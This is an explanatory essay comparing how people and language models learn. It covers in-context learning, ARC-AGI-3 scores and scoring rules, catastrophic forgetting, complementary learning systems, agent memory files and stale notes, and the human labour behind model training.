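A capable model will probably write "red red green", reading a number as repetition and the wavy sign as reversing the row. But the wavy sign could also mean "move the last bead to the front", which fits the third line equally well and gives "red green red" for the fourth. Since the examples fit both rules, the model's choice depends on its inductive bias, which here comes from pretraining on text where reversing a list is much more common than rotating one.

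In-context learning, which became widely known in 2020 with GPT-3, is when a model uses examples in its prompt to do a task. When the model reaches the end of the prompt, its attention layers draw on those examples, which change the numbers passing through the network but not its weights.

Training on next-word prediction may produce this ability because documents are full of patterns that start on one page and continue on the next, such as invented names or the layout of a table. A network that picks these up as it reads will predict better. Pretraining may therefore do for a language model what meta-training on formal languages did for McCoy and Griffiths's network. *Meta-learners’ learning dynamics are unlike learners’* (2019) contrasts ordinary networks, which can learn almost anything but need many examples, with meta-trained ones, which learn quickly within one family of tasks.

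One account of what happens inside the network involves induction heads, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2022. These are parts of the attention layers that find an earlier copy of the current token and predict whatever followed it. They appeared at the point in training when the models became much better at using their context. But simple copying can't produce "red red green", because that row appears nowhere in the examples, so the network would need a more abstract version of the same mechanism.

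Another account is that the model mostly recognises a task it already knows. In 2021 Sang Michael Xie and colleagues described this as Bayesian inference, in which the model uses the examples to infer what kind of document it is reading. Sewon Min and colleagues then gave models examples with random labels, so that a bad review might be labelled "positive", and accuracy on many tasks hardly fell. The models had apparently used the examples to identify the task rather than to learn how to do it. But larger models can learn to give reversed labels when the labels in every example are reversed, which recognition alone doesn't easily explain.

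The network may also carry out a learning procedure as it reads. Shivam Garg and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on lists of inputs and outputs, each from a different random linear function. The trained networks then predicted the outputs of new functions about as well as least squares, the standard statistical method. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that a simplified attention layer can perform a step of gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, on the examples in its input. These were toy networks, and nobody has established that large language models do the same with text. They probably recognise familiar tasks and do something closer to learning with unfamiliar ones.

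### Scored against people on new games

The best measure of how quickly models learn new tasks is the ARC-AGI series of tests, which Chollet based on his definition of intelligence. Each puzzle in the first two tests shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds on a typical puzzle from the first test and about 300 seconds on one from the second. The best models now score 98.5 per cent on the first test and 95.8 per cent on the second, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs them.

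*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a harder test of small video games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five buttons, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar pictures such as keys, so players can rely only on assumptions about things like objects, simple physics and agents, much like Spelke's core knowledge. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two finished every level.

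The score depends on the number of moves. If a model finishes a level in *a* moves and a good first-time human player needs *h*, then

level score = (h / a)²

up to a maximum of 1.15, as *VISTA* (2026) gives the official rule. The human figure is the upper median among those who completed the level, for example the third best of five. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, with weights of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a model can't make up for unfinished levels by being very quick on the others. Suppose a game has five levels. A model matches the human on the first two, takes twice as many moves on the next two and fails the last. It scores (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1)/15, or about 32 per cent.

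At the launch in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. ARC Prize stops a model that uses five times as many moves as people, and a model that finished every level just inside that limit would score about 4 per cent. The models therefore failed to finish most levels, rather than just finishing them slowly.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
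| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Most of the recent standard scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

The two setups differ in what a model keeps between moves. In the standard setup, it carries forward only the notes it writes, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The adapted setup also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses the record when it gets too long. This difference matters more than the amount of reasoning the model does for each move. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapted setup with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points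 more than in the standard setup with maximum effort. In one game described in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), no leading model had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

The adapted setup is the better comparison with people, because people remember why they made their last move. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet also accepts such settings if they are general-purpose and available to every customer, though he admits that using different settings for different companies makes their models harder to compare.

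By this measure, the data gap has closed for small new games. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person tested on 96 per cent of levels. By contrast, an agent that started with random weights needed about 1,300 times as many inputs as people in the key-and-door game described earlier. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) expressed the hope that ARC-AGI-3 would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and machines learn. It does so for moves, but it doesn't count computation. A model can reason for any length of time before each move, and GPT-6 Astra's best standard run cost about $26,000 for 55 games, most of which a person can finish in minutes.

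### Was it learning, seeing or remembering?

Models may have scored low on the earlier ARC tests more because they perceived the grids poorly than because they learned slowly. People see a hole, a mirror image or a diagonal line at a glance, but a language model usually receives the grid as rows of numbers. Chollet's formula counts priors against a learner, so people's quick success on these puzzles should be discounted for the visual skills they gained from evolution and years of experience.

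There is good evidence that visual priors help. In 2025 Keya Hu and colleagues treated the puzzles as pictures and scored 60.4 per cent on the first ARC test with small image networks trained only on ARC data. Case and Danger used no neural network in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their program searches for a short rule that explains the examples, guided by hand-written detectors based on core knowledge. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public puzzles in the second test, using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time for each puzzle.

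Networks can also learn to solve some of these puzzles from very little data. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on about a thousand puzzles in an hour and a half, and it solved 44 per cent of the test. Vakde points out that the training puzzles contain every concept the evaluation requires, so the network had to recombine ideas more than discover them. According to ARC Prize, another program, CompressARC, solves roughly 20 to 34 per cent of the same test by training on one puzzle at a time, with no pretraining or outside data.

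Researchers disagree about whether vision is also the main obstacle in ARC-AGI-3. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception matters more than planning. The benchmark's designers disagree, because Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on one game by itself and 97.1 per cent with software that researchers had tailored to a few of the public games. They infer that the model could already read the grid but lacked a strategy. That inference is weaker if the software also helped the model interpret the screen.

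A high score might also come from practice on similar tasks. While solving an ARC puzzle written as numbers, Google's Gemini 3 referred to the right colours, although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour. ARC's designers take this as a strong sign that its training data included ARC puzzles. They add that a developer could generate millions of puzzles, have a model solve them and train it on the correct solutions, leaving little for it to learn during the test. For ARC-AGI-3, they kept 110 games private and made them different from the 25 public ones. A model therefore can't simply recall the private games, but its developer could still have trained it on thousands of invented games of the same general type, and companies don't publish their training data. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the result impressive but says the key question is how well this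 ability holds up outside such tests.

Some independent evidence comes from Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea that has fewer than 200 speakers and hardly appears on the internet. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a Kalamang grammar book, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences. Tanzer studied the same materials himself. Translating from English into Kalamang, he scored 57.0 on a 0-to-100 scale of overlap with a reference translation, and the best model scored 45.8. In 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the whole book in its context, roughly matched him in that direction but remained behind when translating into English. Later work found that the models learned mostly from the translated sentences and got little from the explanations of grammar. So by 2024 a pretrained model could learn part of a new language from about as much material as an educated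 adult could, though perhaps in a different way.

### The price of a skill in the parameters

*The data black hole at the center of AI* discusses the other kind of learning, in which developers change a model's parameters so that it performs a skill reliably without examples in its prompt. Patel says this takes hundreds of experts per skill and hundreds to thousands of attempts per problem.

The number of attempts follows from how reinforcement learning usually works on language models. In GRPO, the method Patel mentions, the model writes a group of answers to one problem and a program marks them. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If every answer is wrong, the model learns nothing from the group. If the model succeeds 1 per cent of the time, eight attempts have only an 8 per cent chance of including a success, while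 500 have a 99 per cent chance. A right-or-wrong mark also carries at most one bit of information, however long the answer, whereas a student who gets stuck can read a worked solution and see which step went wrong.

Several published results seem to show that far fewer examples are enough. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on just 1,000 problems with worked solutions, and its score on a 30-question mathematics competition rose from 8 correct answers to 15. Training on all 59,000 problems they had collected raised the score only to 16. Yiping Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model by reinforcement learning on a single problem. Its score on a mathematics test rose from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent, as high as with 1,200 problems.

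These experiments support half of Patel's claim. Wang's model attempted its one problem about a thousand times in each training step, over many hundreds of steps. Most of the improvement came from putting answers in the required format, and only 8.6 points came from anything else. Both models had seen a great deal of mathematics in pretraining. The results show that a small number of examples can bring out a skill a model already has, but they are little evidence of how much training a model needs to learn a skill it lacks.

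Learning new knowledge takes much more data. In *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024), Zitong Yang and colleagues tried to teach a language model the contents of 265 books and articles, totalling 1.3 million tokens. They tested it on multiple-choice questions without giving it the text. It got 39.5 per cent right before training and 38.2 per cent after training on the original text. They then had a stronger model write 455 million tokens of new text about the people, places and ideas in the documents and how they were related. Training on this text raised the score to 56.2 per cent, a gain about four fifths as large as the one from letting the model look up passages in the original text.

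The model therefore had to train on about 350 times as much text as the original documents contained to learn most of what was in them. Students don't read a book in 350 different wordings before an exam, and a model with the book in its context doesn't need to either. The factor measures how inefficiently ordinary training stores a small amount of new text, not how much data it takes to learn a profession, and a better method could reduce it. But it is in the range Patel describes, and the model had already been pretrained.

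His figure of hundreds of experts is harder to test. Companies want models that handle every common variation of a job and rarely make mistakes, which takes more examples than learning the basics. They may also buy more data than they need because it costs little compared with what they earn from the result. So the number of experts hired, like the amount of pretraining text, is only an upper limit on what a model requires.

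### Why new training damages old skills

In-context learning avoids this problem but lasts only as long as the context. A model that has learned the bead notation in one conversation will have to learn it again in the next. Even if a model finishes an ARC-AGI-3 game as efficiently as a person, it will have to work out the rules again the next day unless someone has saved its notes, whereas a person would normally do better the second time.

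Updating the parameters has the opposite problem, that learning a new skill can overwrite old ones, because the same weights support many skills. For example, a network with two weights outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at 1. It already does task A, which is to output 2 for the input (1, 1). A developer then trains it on task B, which is to output 3 for the input (1, 0). The second input is zero, so only w₁ affects the error, and training raises it to 3. The network now does task B perfectly, but its output for task A has risen from 2 to 4.

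Weights of 3 and −1 would have solved both tasks. Training on B alone doesn't find them, because the loss doesn't measure performance on A. The network learns them easily if the developer mixes examples of both tasks.

Psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem, now called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. They taught a small network to add one to other numbers, then to add two, and it almost immediately lost most of its ability to add one. People forget too, but children don't forget how to add when they learn the two times table.

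The obvious remedy is to keep training on old material along with the new. This works well, but the developer has to store old data or generate substitutes, and every small update takes more computation. Another approach is to identify the weights that matter most for old skills and penalise changes to them. This protects the old skills but leaves less capacity for new ones.

### A fast store and a slow one

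Animals have to solve the same problem, and the best-known explanation of how they do it is complementary learning systems theory, which James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995. The hippocampus stores each episode after one experience, using patterns of activity that overlap as little as possible, so that the memory of today's parking space doesn't overwrite the memory of yesterday's. The cortex uses overlapping patterns, which are good for generalising because learning about one bird also changes its predictions about others. But overlap also means that new learning can easily disturb old learning, so the cortex has to change slowly. The hippocampus replays its episodes over days or longer, mixed in with other experience, and the cortex gradually absorbs what they have in common.

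McClelland and colleagues tested the idea on a network that had learned facts about plants and animals. They then taught it about penguins, which are birds but swim and don't fly. The network learned quickly when trained on penguins alone, but its knowledge of other animals got worse. Mixing penguins in with the other animals made learning slower but preserved that knowledge.

Some of the evidence comes from patients with hippocampal damage. In 1953, surgeons removed much of Henry Molaison's hippocampus on both sides. He could no longer form lasting memories of events, but he kept many older ones. He could still improve at tasks such as tracing a shape seen in a mirror, although he didn't remember practising them.

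The cortex doesn't always learn slowly, however. In 2007 Dorothy Tse and colleagues trained rats for several weeks to find different flavours of food in different places. The rats then learned two new pairs of flavour and place in a single trial, and remembered them even when the experimenters destroyed the hippocampus 48 hours later. The cortex can apparently absorb new information quickly when it fits an existing framework. Penguins caused trouble in the network largely because they didn't fit what it had already learned. Mice without a hippocampus still learn mazes rapidly, which is a more serious problem for any version of the theory in which all fast learning depends on the hippocampus.

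Today's language models have something like both stores. The context holds new information after one exposure, and the parameters hold general knowledge acquired slowly. But the models have no routine equivalent of consolidation, the process that would move information worth keeping from the context into the parameters.

### Moving context into the parameters

SEAL, by Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues (2025), is one of several recent methods for teaching trained models new information. A model reads a passage and writes its own study notes, such as a list of the passage's implications. The researchers train a copy of the model on those notes and ask it questions without the passage. They then use reinforcement learning to train the model to write the kinds of notes that led to the best answers. Training on the passage alone gave 33.5 per cent correct answers, barely better than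 no training. With notes the model wrote before reinforcement learning, the score was 39.7 per cent. With notes it wrote afterwards, the score was 47.0 per cent, slightly better than with notes from GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

SEAL helps a model learn more from new text, but it doesn't prevent forgetting. As SEAL updated a model on one passage after another, the model's performance on earlier passages gradually declined.

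In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a way to reduce forgetting. Part of their model is a large table of memory slots, and each token uses only a few of them. To teach the model a new fact, they update only the slots that the fact uses much more heavily than ordinary text does. The hippocampus is thought to keep episodes separate in a similar way. After teaching the model new facts, they tested it on general-knowledge questions it could previously answer. Its score fell by 89 per cent after ordinary training on all the weights, by 71 per cent after a popular method that trains only a small set of added weights, and by 11 per cent after updating only the selected slots. The model learned the new facts as well with the slot method as with the other two.

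A third method uses in-context learning to train the model's weights. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Idan Shenfeld and colleagues give one copy of a model a demonstration of the new task and give another copy only the task. The second copy writes an answer, and training moves its predictions towards those the first copy makes for the same answer. Because the second copy trains on its own answers, its weights need to change less than if it had to imitate an expert's wording. Models trained this way learned new tasks better and forgot much less than models given ordinary training on the demonstrations, and a single model could learn several skills in turn without getting worse at the earlier ones.

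These experiments involve short sequences of skills, at most a few thousand facts, and models far smaller than the leading ones. A person keeps learning for decades, but nobody has published a test of whether any of these methods would keep working over thousands of successive updates. The methods also rely on the model's developers to decide what is worth storing, whereas an animal has to decide for itself.

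## What do people and machines keep in memory outside themselves?

Most developers of AI assistants let the model keep notes rather than change its parameters. A program saves what the model writes and later puts it back into the context, much as a person looks things up in a diary. People call both external memory. For a person, the term means information kept outside the head, but for a model it means information kept outside the parameters, which includes the text the model is currently reading as well as files on a disk.

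| What it holds | Person | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting knowledge | Synapses | Parameters |
| What the learner is working on now | Working memory, a few items | Context, up to about a million tokens in many models |
| Records that outlast the task | Notebooks, books, phones | Memory files, databases, the web |

Comparisons between people and machines are misleading when they classify similar kinds of memory differently. If we count a model's context as external and a person's working memory as internal, machines will seem to depend on external memory far more than people do, but only because of that choice.

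### What people can hold in mind

Working memory is what someone can keep in mind and use over a few seconds. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its limit at about seven chunks, and later estimates are nearer four. A chunk is whatever a person treats as one unit, so FBICIA is six chunks to someone who sees only letters and two to someone who recognizes FBI and CIA.

To multiply 47 by 86 mentally, you have to keep 282 (47 × 6) in mind while you work out 3,760 (47 × 80), and then add them to get 4,042. On paper, you never need to remember more than a digit or two, because the paper holds the intermediate results. The problem gets easier even though your brain is no better at arithmetic.

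Reminders help in the same way. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* cites experiments in which reminders cut memory errors by a factor of ten or more.

### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argue that external aids can be part of a person's mind. One of their examples is Tetris, a video game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it mentally takes about 1,000. Players therefore often press the button just to find out whether a shape will fit. We would call the turning thinking if a brain implant did it, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat pressing the button differently.

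Their other example is about belief. Inga wants to visit a museum, remembers it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address in it and goes there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry has the same function for him as memory has for Inga.

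Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his memory because he consults it whenever it is relevant, can get at the information easily and trusts it automatically. He also accepted each entry as true when he wrote it, though they are less sure that this fourth condition is necessary. They think the internet would not meet several of these conditions for most people.

The best-known objection, made by Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa in 2001, is that a mind can depend on something that isn't part of it, just as a cyclist depends on a bicycle that isn't part of the cyclist's body. They also argue that ink marks mean something only because people agree on how to read them, whereas thoughts have meaning without a reader. Clark has replied that someone who imagines a Venn diagram is also using symbols with an agreed meaning, and nobody doubts that this is thinking.

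Clark's reply answers the point about meaning, but Otto's notebook also differs from Inga's memory in a more practical way. If Inga hears that the museum has moved, she will probably change her plans for lunch nearby without searching her memory for them. Otto's notebook will contain both the new address and the old lunch plan until he finds the plan and crosses it out. Whether or not the notebook is part of his mind, Otto has the same problem as agents with memory files, because the notebook doesn't update itself and he trusts whatever it contains.

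### Do people forget what they have saved?

*The cost of saving* cites Socrates' warning in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing would weaken memory. In 2011 Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner tested a modern version of his claim by having people type trivia into a computer. People who expected the computer to save the trivia remembered less of it than people who expected the computer to erase it. In another experiment, people remembered which folder held a fact better than they remembered the fact itself.

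One experiment tested whether hard questions make people think of the internet. Participants answered easy or hard trivia questions, then pressed a key to indicate the colour of each word on a screen. After hard questions, they responded more slowly to words such as "Google", as if the meaning had distracted them.

Later experiments have not replicated this last result. Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 234 people and reported no significant effect in 2018. Sparrow objected that they had shown each word several times and used outdated computer terms. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, fixed both problems. After hard questions, his participants responded to internet words in 821 milliseconds on average and to other words in 825. His data were five times more likely if there was no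 effect than if there was one.

Neither team retested the recall experiments, which other research supports. In *Digital amnesia*, people remembered works of art much less well after taking a screenshot than after just looking, possibly because people stop trying to remember something once they have a copy. In *The effect of learning strategies on offloading decisions in response recall*, people put effort into studying when they expected to have no copy later, and relied on the copy when they expected to have one.

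*Consequences of cognitive offloading* supports this explanation. Its participants copied a coloured pattern on a screen, and those who could easily look back at the original did the task better but remembered the pattern less well afterwards. But when the experimenters made people rely on the original as much as possible and warned them about a memory test, those people remembered the pattern almost as well as anyone else. Saving something can also free up memory. *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments* describes an experiment by Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone in which people who saved one list of words on a computer found it easier to learn the next list.

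### How a network looks something up

A computer usually finds stored information by its address, such as the third line of a file. Content-based lookup finds it by what it contains. Suppose a memory holds three items, each a pair of numbers, and a network wants whatever most resembles the query (1, 0). The program first compares the query with each item. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two pairs when drawn as arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The program then turns the three similarities s₁, s₂ and s₃ into weights that add up to one:

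weight of item i = exp(b × sᵢ) / (exp(b × s₁) + exp(b × s₂) + exp(b × s₃))

The number b determines how strongly the lookup favours the closest match.

| Stored item | Similarity to (1, 0) | Weight if b = 1 | Weight if b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.18 | 0.00004 |

The result is the weighted average of the items. If b is 1, this is

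0.49 × (1, 0) + 0.33 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.18 × (0, 1) ≈ (0.69, 0.44)

which is a blend of all three. If b is 10, the result is about (0.99, 0.01), almost exactly the first item.

The blending makes training possible because a slightly different query gives a slightly different result, so the training program can calculate how to change the network's weights to get a better result. If the lookup returned only the closest item, most small changes to the query would have no effect, and a few would switch the result to another item.

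In *Neural Turing Machines* (2014), Graves, Wayne and Danihelka attached a memory of this kind to a small network. It could also write to the memory, by partly erasing a row and adding new numbers, and could move from one row to the next. They trained it to copy sequences of up to 20 items. It learned faster than a network without the separate memory and could then copy much longer sequences, which suggests it had learned a general procedure for copying. DeepMind's differentiable neural computer (2016) also kept track of which rows were free and the order in which it had filled them. After training on random sets of connected points, it could plan routes on the London Underground from a description of the map.

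These designs were hard to train on large problems, and few developers use them today, but every transformer still uses this kind of lookup. *Implementing Neural Turing Machines* (2018) points out how similar it is to the attention used in translation programs. An attention layer makes a query from the current token, compares it with a key from each earlier token, and averages the values that go with those keys. The context is therefore a memory that the model searches by content each time it produces a token.

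### From retrieval to memory files

A library won't fit in a language model's context, so a separate program has to select what goes in. In 2020 Patrick Lewis and colleagues called their version retrieval-augmented generation. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages. One network turned each passage into a list of numbers, and a second did the same for each question. The system found the few passages whose numbers best matched the question's, and a language model used those passages to write an answer.

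The team could update the system's knowledge by replacing the library, without retraining. They tested this by asking about political offices that changed hands between 2016 and 2018. With a 2016 copy of Wikipedia, the system named about 70 per cent of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with a 2018 copy it did about as well on the 2018 leaders.

Today's agents also write their own records. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives Claude models a folder that remains between sessions, where they can create, read, change and delete files. The model opens files only as needed, which leaves more of the context for the current task.

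ChatGPT's memory began in 2024 as a list of notes, saved mostly when a user asked it to remember something. These notes tended to go out of date, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026). Since 2025 a background process has also drawn on past conversations, and the 2026 version can update a note that someone is going to Singapore in July to say that they went. None of this changes the model's parameters. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) explains that when ChatGPT "remembers" that a user is vegetarian, other software has saved that fact and adds it to each new conversation.

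### How much the notes help

In *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Waseem, Shuvo and colleagues (2026) gave three models 40 shopping tasks, each with six purchases that could depend on earlier ones. The models saw one purchase at a time, without the earlier conversation, so they could learn about previous choices only from a memory system. The models got 24 per cent of the purchases right without memory and 32 per cent with Mem0, the best of three systems. Even with three attempts, they completed all six purchases in no more than 2.5 per cent of cases.

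The benefit varied a lot between models. Mem0 raised GPT-5.5's score from 18 to 34 per cent but didn't help Gemini 3.5 Flash at all. Another system, Acontext, retrieved the most records and helped least. The models used an estimated 15 per cent of its records, compared with 84 per cent of Mem0's, according to an automatic check. Waseem and colleagues didn't test a model that kept the whole conversation in its context, so we can't tell how much of the difficulty came from the memory systems rather than the tasks.

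In *LiveMACE* (2026), memory reduced each of the five agents' worst losses in a test based on financial markets. The Gemini agent built the largest store of notes, and their quality was high, but it used them less effectively than the other four agents used theirs.

Memory helped more in the ARC-AGI-3 games described earlier, where GPT-6 Astra did far better in the setup that preserved its earlier reasoning. One likely reason is that a full record keeps details that a short note leaves out.

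However, a model can perform worse when irrelevant text stays in its context. Anthropic reported in 2025 that automatically clearing old material from the context improved an agent's performance on an internal search test by 29 per cent. Adding memory files as well raised the improvement to 39 per cent, so most of the gain came from removing text.

### Missed notes and stale notes

The simplest way for a memory system to fail is to not retrieve the right note. Mem0 retrieved nothing in 27 of its 360 runs on the shopping tasks. But models also fail when they are given the right note.

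*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice that something they were told is no longer true. In one example, a user mentions cycling to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The user never says that the cycling has stopped, but an assistant should infer that it has.

When asked directly about the old habit, a memory system called LightMem retrieved the newer information 77.5 per cent of the time, but the model using it still answered wrongly in 56 per cent of those cases. When the question took the old habit for granted, for example by asking for a bicycle maintenance plan, the model was wrong in 99 per cent of them.

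Larger models did better but made the same kind of mistake. With the whole conversation in its context, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 92 per cent of questions about the easier conflicts correctly when asked directly, but 30 per cent when the question assumed the old fact. It scored 55.2 per cent overall, the best of the existing systems. These results are from May 2026, and newer models may do better.

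Outdated notes can also do more harm than irrelevant ones. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave two small models four numbered statements and told them that later statements replaced earlier ones. When one statement gave the current answer and the other three were unrelated, both models were always right. Replacing one unrelated statement with an outdated answer lowered one model's score to 44.6 per cent and the other's to 87.8 per cent.

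In a separate test, the weaker model's accuracy fell from 45 to 32 per cent as the retrieved text grew from 64 to 512 tokens, although the text always included the updated answer. This may be partly because many of the "updates" were false. For example, the models had to answer that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, while their pretraining favoured the real author, Pierre Beaumarchais.

Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, avoided that problem by using facts a model could get only from the prompt, such as which room a meeting is in. The prompt gave the correct room from a calendar, along with an old note naming a different room. The largest model they tested, with 8 billion parameters, always ignored the old note in its plain form but always followed it in the most misleading version, which made the note look newer than the calendar entry. A later date is usually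 a good reason to trust a note, so this is hardly a reasoning failure, but it means that one wrong date in a memory file can lead a model to disregard the correct information.

The most promising remedy is to resolve conflicts when a new note arrives instead of leaving them for the model to sort out later. Chao and colleagues built a system that checks each new note against the old ones and marks those that no longer hold. With the same small model, it raised the score on their test from 8.7 to 68.0 per cent. Bronsdon, whose newsletter is sponsored by a memory company, reports results from another test in which the facts had changed. An agent that only added notes scored 0.21, one with no memory scored 0.31, and one that retired outdated notes scored 0.95.

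This makes the software more like Inga's memory than Otto's notebook. But Chao and colleagues' system still scored only 32 to 43 per cent on requests that didn't mention the old fact at all, such as a request for a commuting plan.

### Do machines depend on outside memory more than people do?

A model depends entirely on outside records for anything that happened after its training, much as Otto, the man with Alzheimer's disease in "The Extended Mind", depends on his notebook. Without those records, it resembles Henry Molaison, who could form almost no new memories of events after his surgery. A person who looks up the same recipe every week will eventually know it by heart, while a model with fixed parameters has to read it every time. The offloading experiments suggest that people still learn from a record they expect to keep, though less than they otherwise would.

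Models depend less than people do on outside memory for general knowledge. In 2025 John Morris and colleagues estimated that a language model can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that holds for a model with 5 trillion parameters, Patel's figure for the largest, it could store about 18 trillion bits. At 4 bits per token, the figure used earlier, that is enough to hold the text of the English Wikipedia several hundred times over. Morris and colleagues' models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so this is a long extrapolation. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from memory tests that an adult retains about a billion bits. The methods are too different for an exact comparison, but the estimates would have to be off by a factor of thousands for an adult to retain more than the model.

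A model's outside memory is also easier to share. Someone who copies Otto's notebook may not understand his abbreviations, but a developer can copy both the files and the model that wrote them. A thousand agents can then use what one of them learned without repeating its experience. In *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026), other models could also use notes that one agent had organised. Mistakes spread just as easily, so one wrong date could mislead all thousand agents.

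People can do a lot without written records, though they also rely on what others teach them. Polynesian sailors crossed thousands of kilometres of ocean without charts. In 1935 Avdo Međedović, a singer who couldn't read, dictated an epic of more than 12,000 lines to the scholar Milman Parry. But Parry's assistant Albert Lord found that singers who claimed to repeat a song word for word changed it from one performance to the next. They remembered the story and the style, and composed many of the lines as they sang.

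Memory alone works for a story but not for a list of debts. Much of the earliest known writing, from Mesopotamia more than 5,000 years ago, records quantities of goods such as grain and livestock. Accounting, engineering and most of science need exact figures that nobody could remember, so in these fields people depend on outside memory at least as much as machines do.

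## How much of what each can do was supplied by other people?

Comparisons of data efficiency count the words a child hears or the tokens a model reads, but not the experience other people needed to produce them. An engineer who looks up the strength of a steel beam in a handbook similarly relies on tests that other people did. Those tests don't count as the engineer's own experience, so the engineer seems to know a lot after learning very little.

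### What people put into a language model

The largest human contribution to a language model is its pretraining text, and most of the people who wrote it weren't trying to teach a machine anything. The later stages of training use work that AI companies pay for.

Some of that work is rating, in which a person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers train a second network to predict these choices and use its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of raters in the tens of thousands.

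Companies also hire experts to write demonstrations for models to imitate. *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes job advertisements from two suppliers of such data, Mercor and Surge. The two companies want Word specialists to turn old documents into polished files, lawyers to write realistic merger paperwork, and consultants to write market research. Experts also write rubrics, lists of what a good answer must contain. For a contract review, a rubric might include a point for noticing a missing liability clause. A program, often another language model, then marks answers against the rubric.

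Finally, agents need somewhere to practise, such as a copy of an online shop. Engineers build the copy, set the tasks and write the program that checks whether the agent ordered the right item.

Patel estimates that the companies supplying all this earn billions of dollars a year. The few published figures fit that estimate. Reuters reported in 2025 that Surge had taken in more than $1 billion in 2024. Mercor said in October 2025 that it was paying its experts over $1.5 million a day, at an average of about $85 an hour, which comes to roughly 17,600 hours of work a day. That is more than the 16,000 or so hours a graduate has spent in class over thirteen years of school and four of university. Several AI developers share that work, but every copy of a model has what the model learned from it.

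People also design the network and the training procedure. Patel thinks this design work matters less than the data, because the best open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. A rival can copy much of a model's knowledge by asking it questions, but can't copy its training tricks that way. The small gap is weak evidence, since tricks also spread through published papers and researchers who change jobs.

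### Go with and without human games

One way to measure how much a contribution matters is to retrain the system without it, as DeepMind did with the board game Go.

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained the first version, AlphaGo, to imitate people. A network learned from 30 million positions in online games to predict an expert's next move, and was right 57 per cent of the time. A copy of it then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. Another network learned to predict the winner from 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play. During a match, AlphaGo searched ahead, using a move-predicting network to choose which moves to consider and the winner-predicting network to judge the positions they led to. The search worked better with the network that imitated people than with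 the stronger one trained by self-play, probably because people consider a wider range of good moves.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which was trained without human games. It started with random weights and played itself. Before each move it searched through 1,600 simulated continuations, and training then moved the network's choices towards the search's, which were slightly better. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

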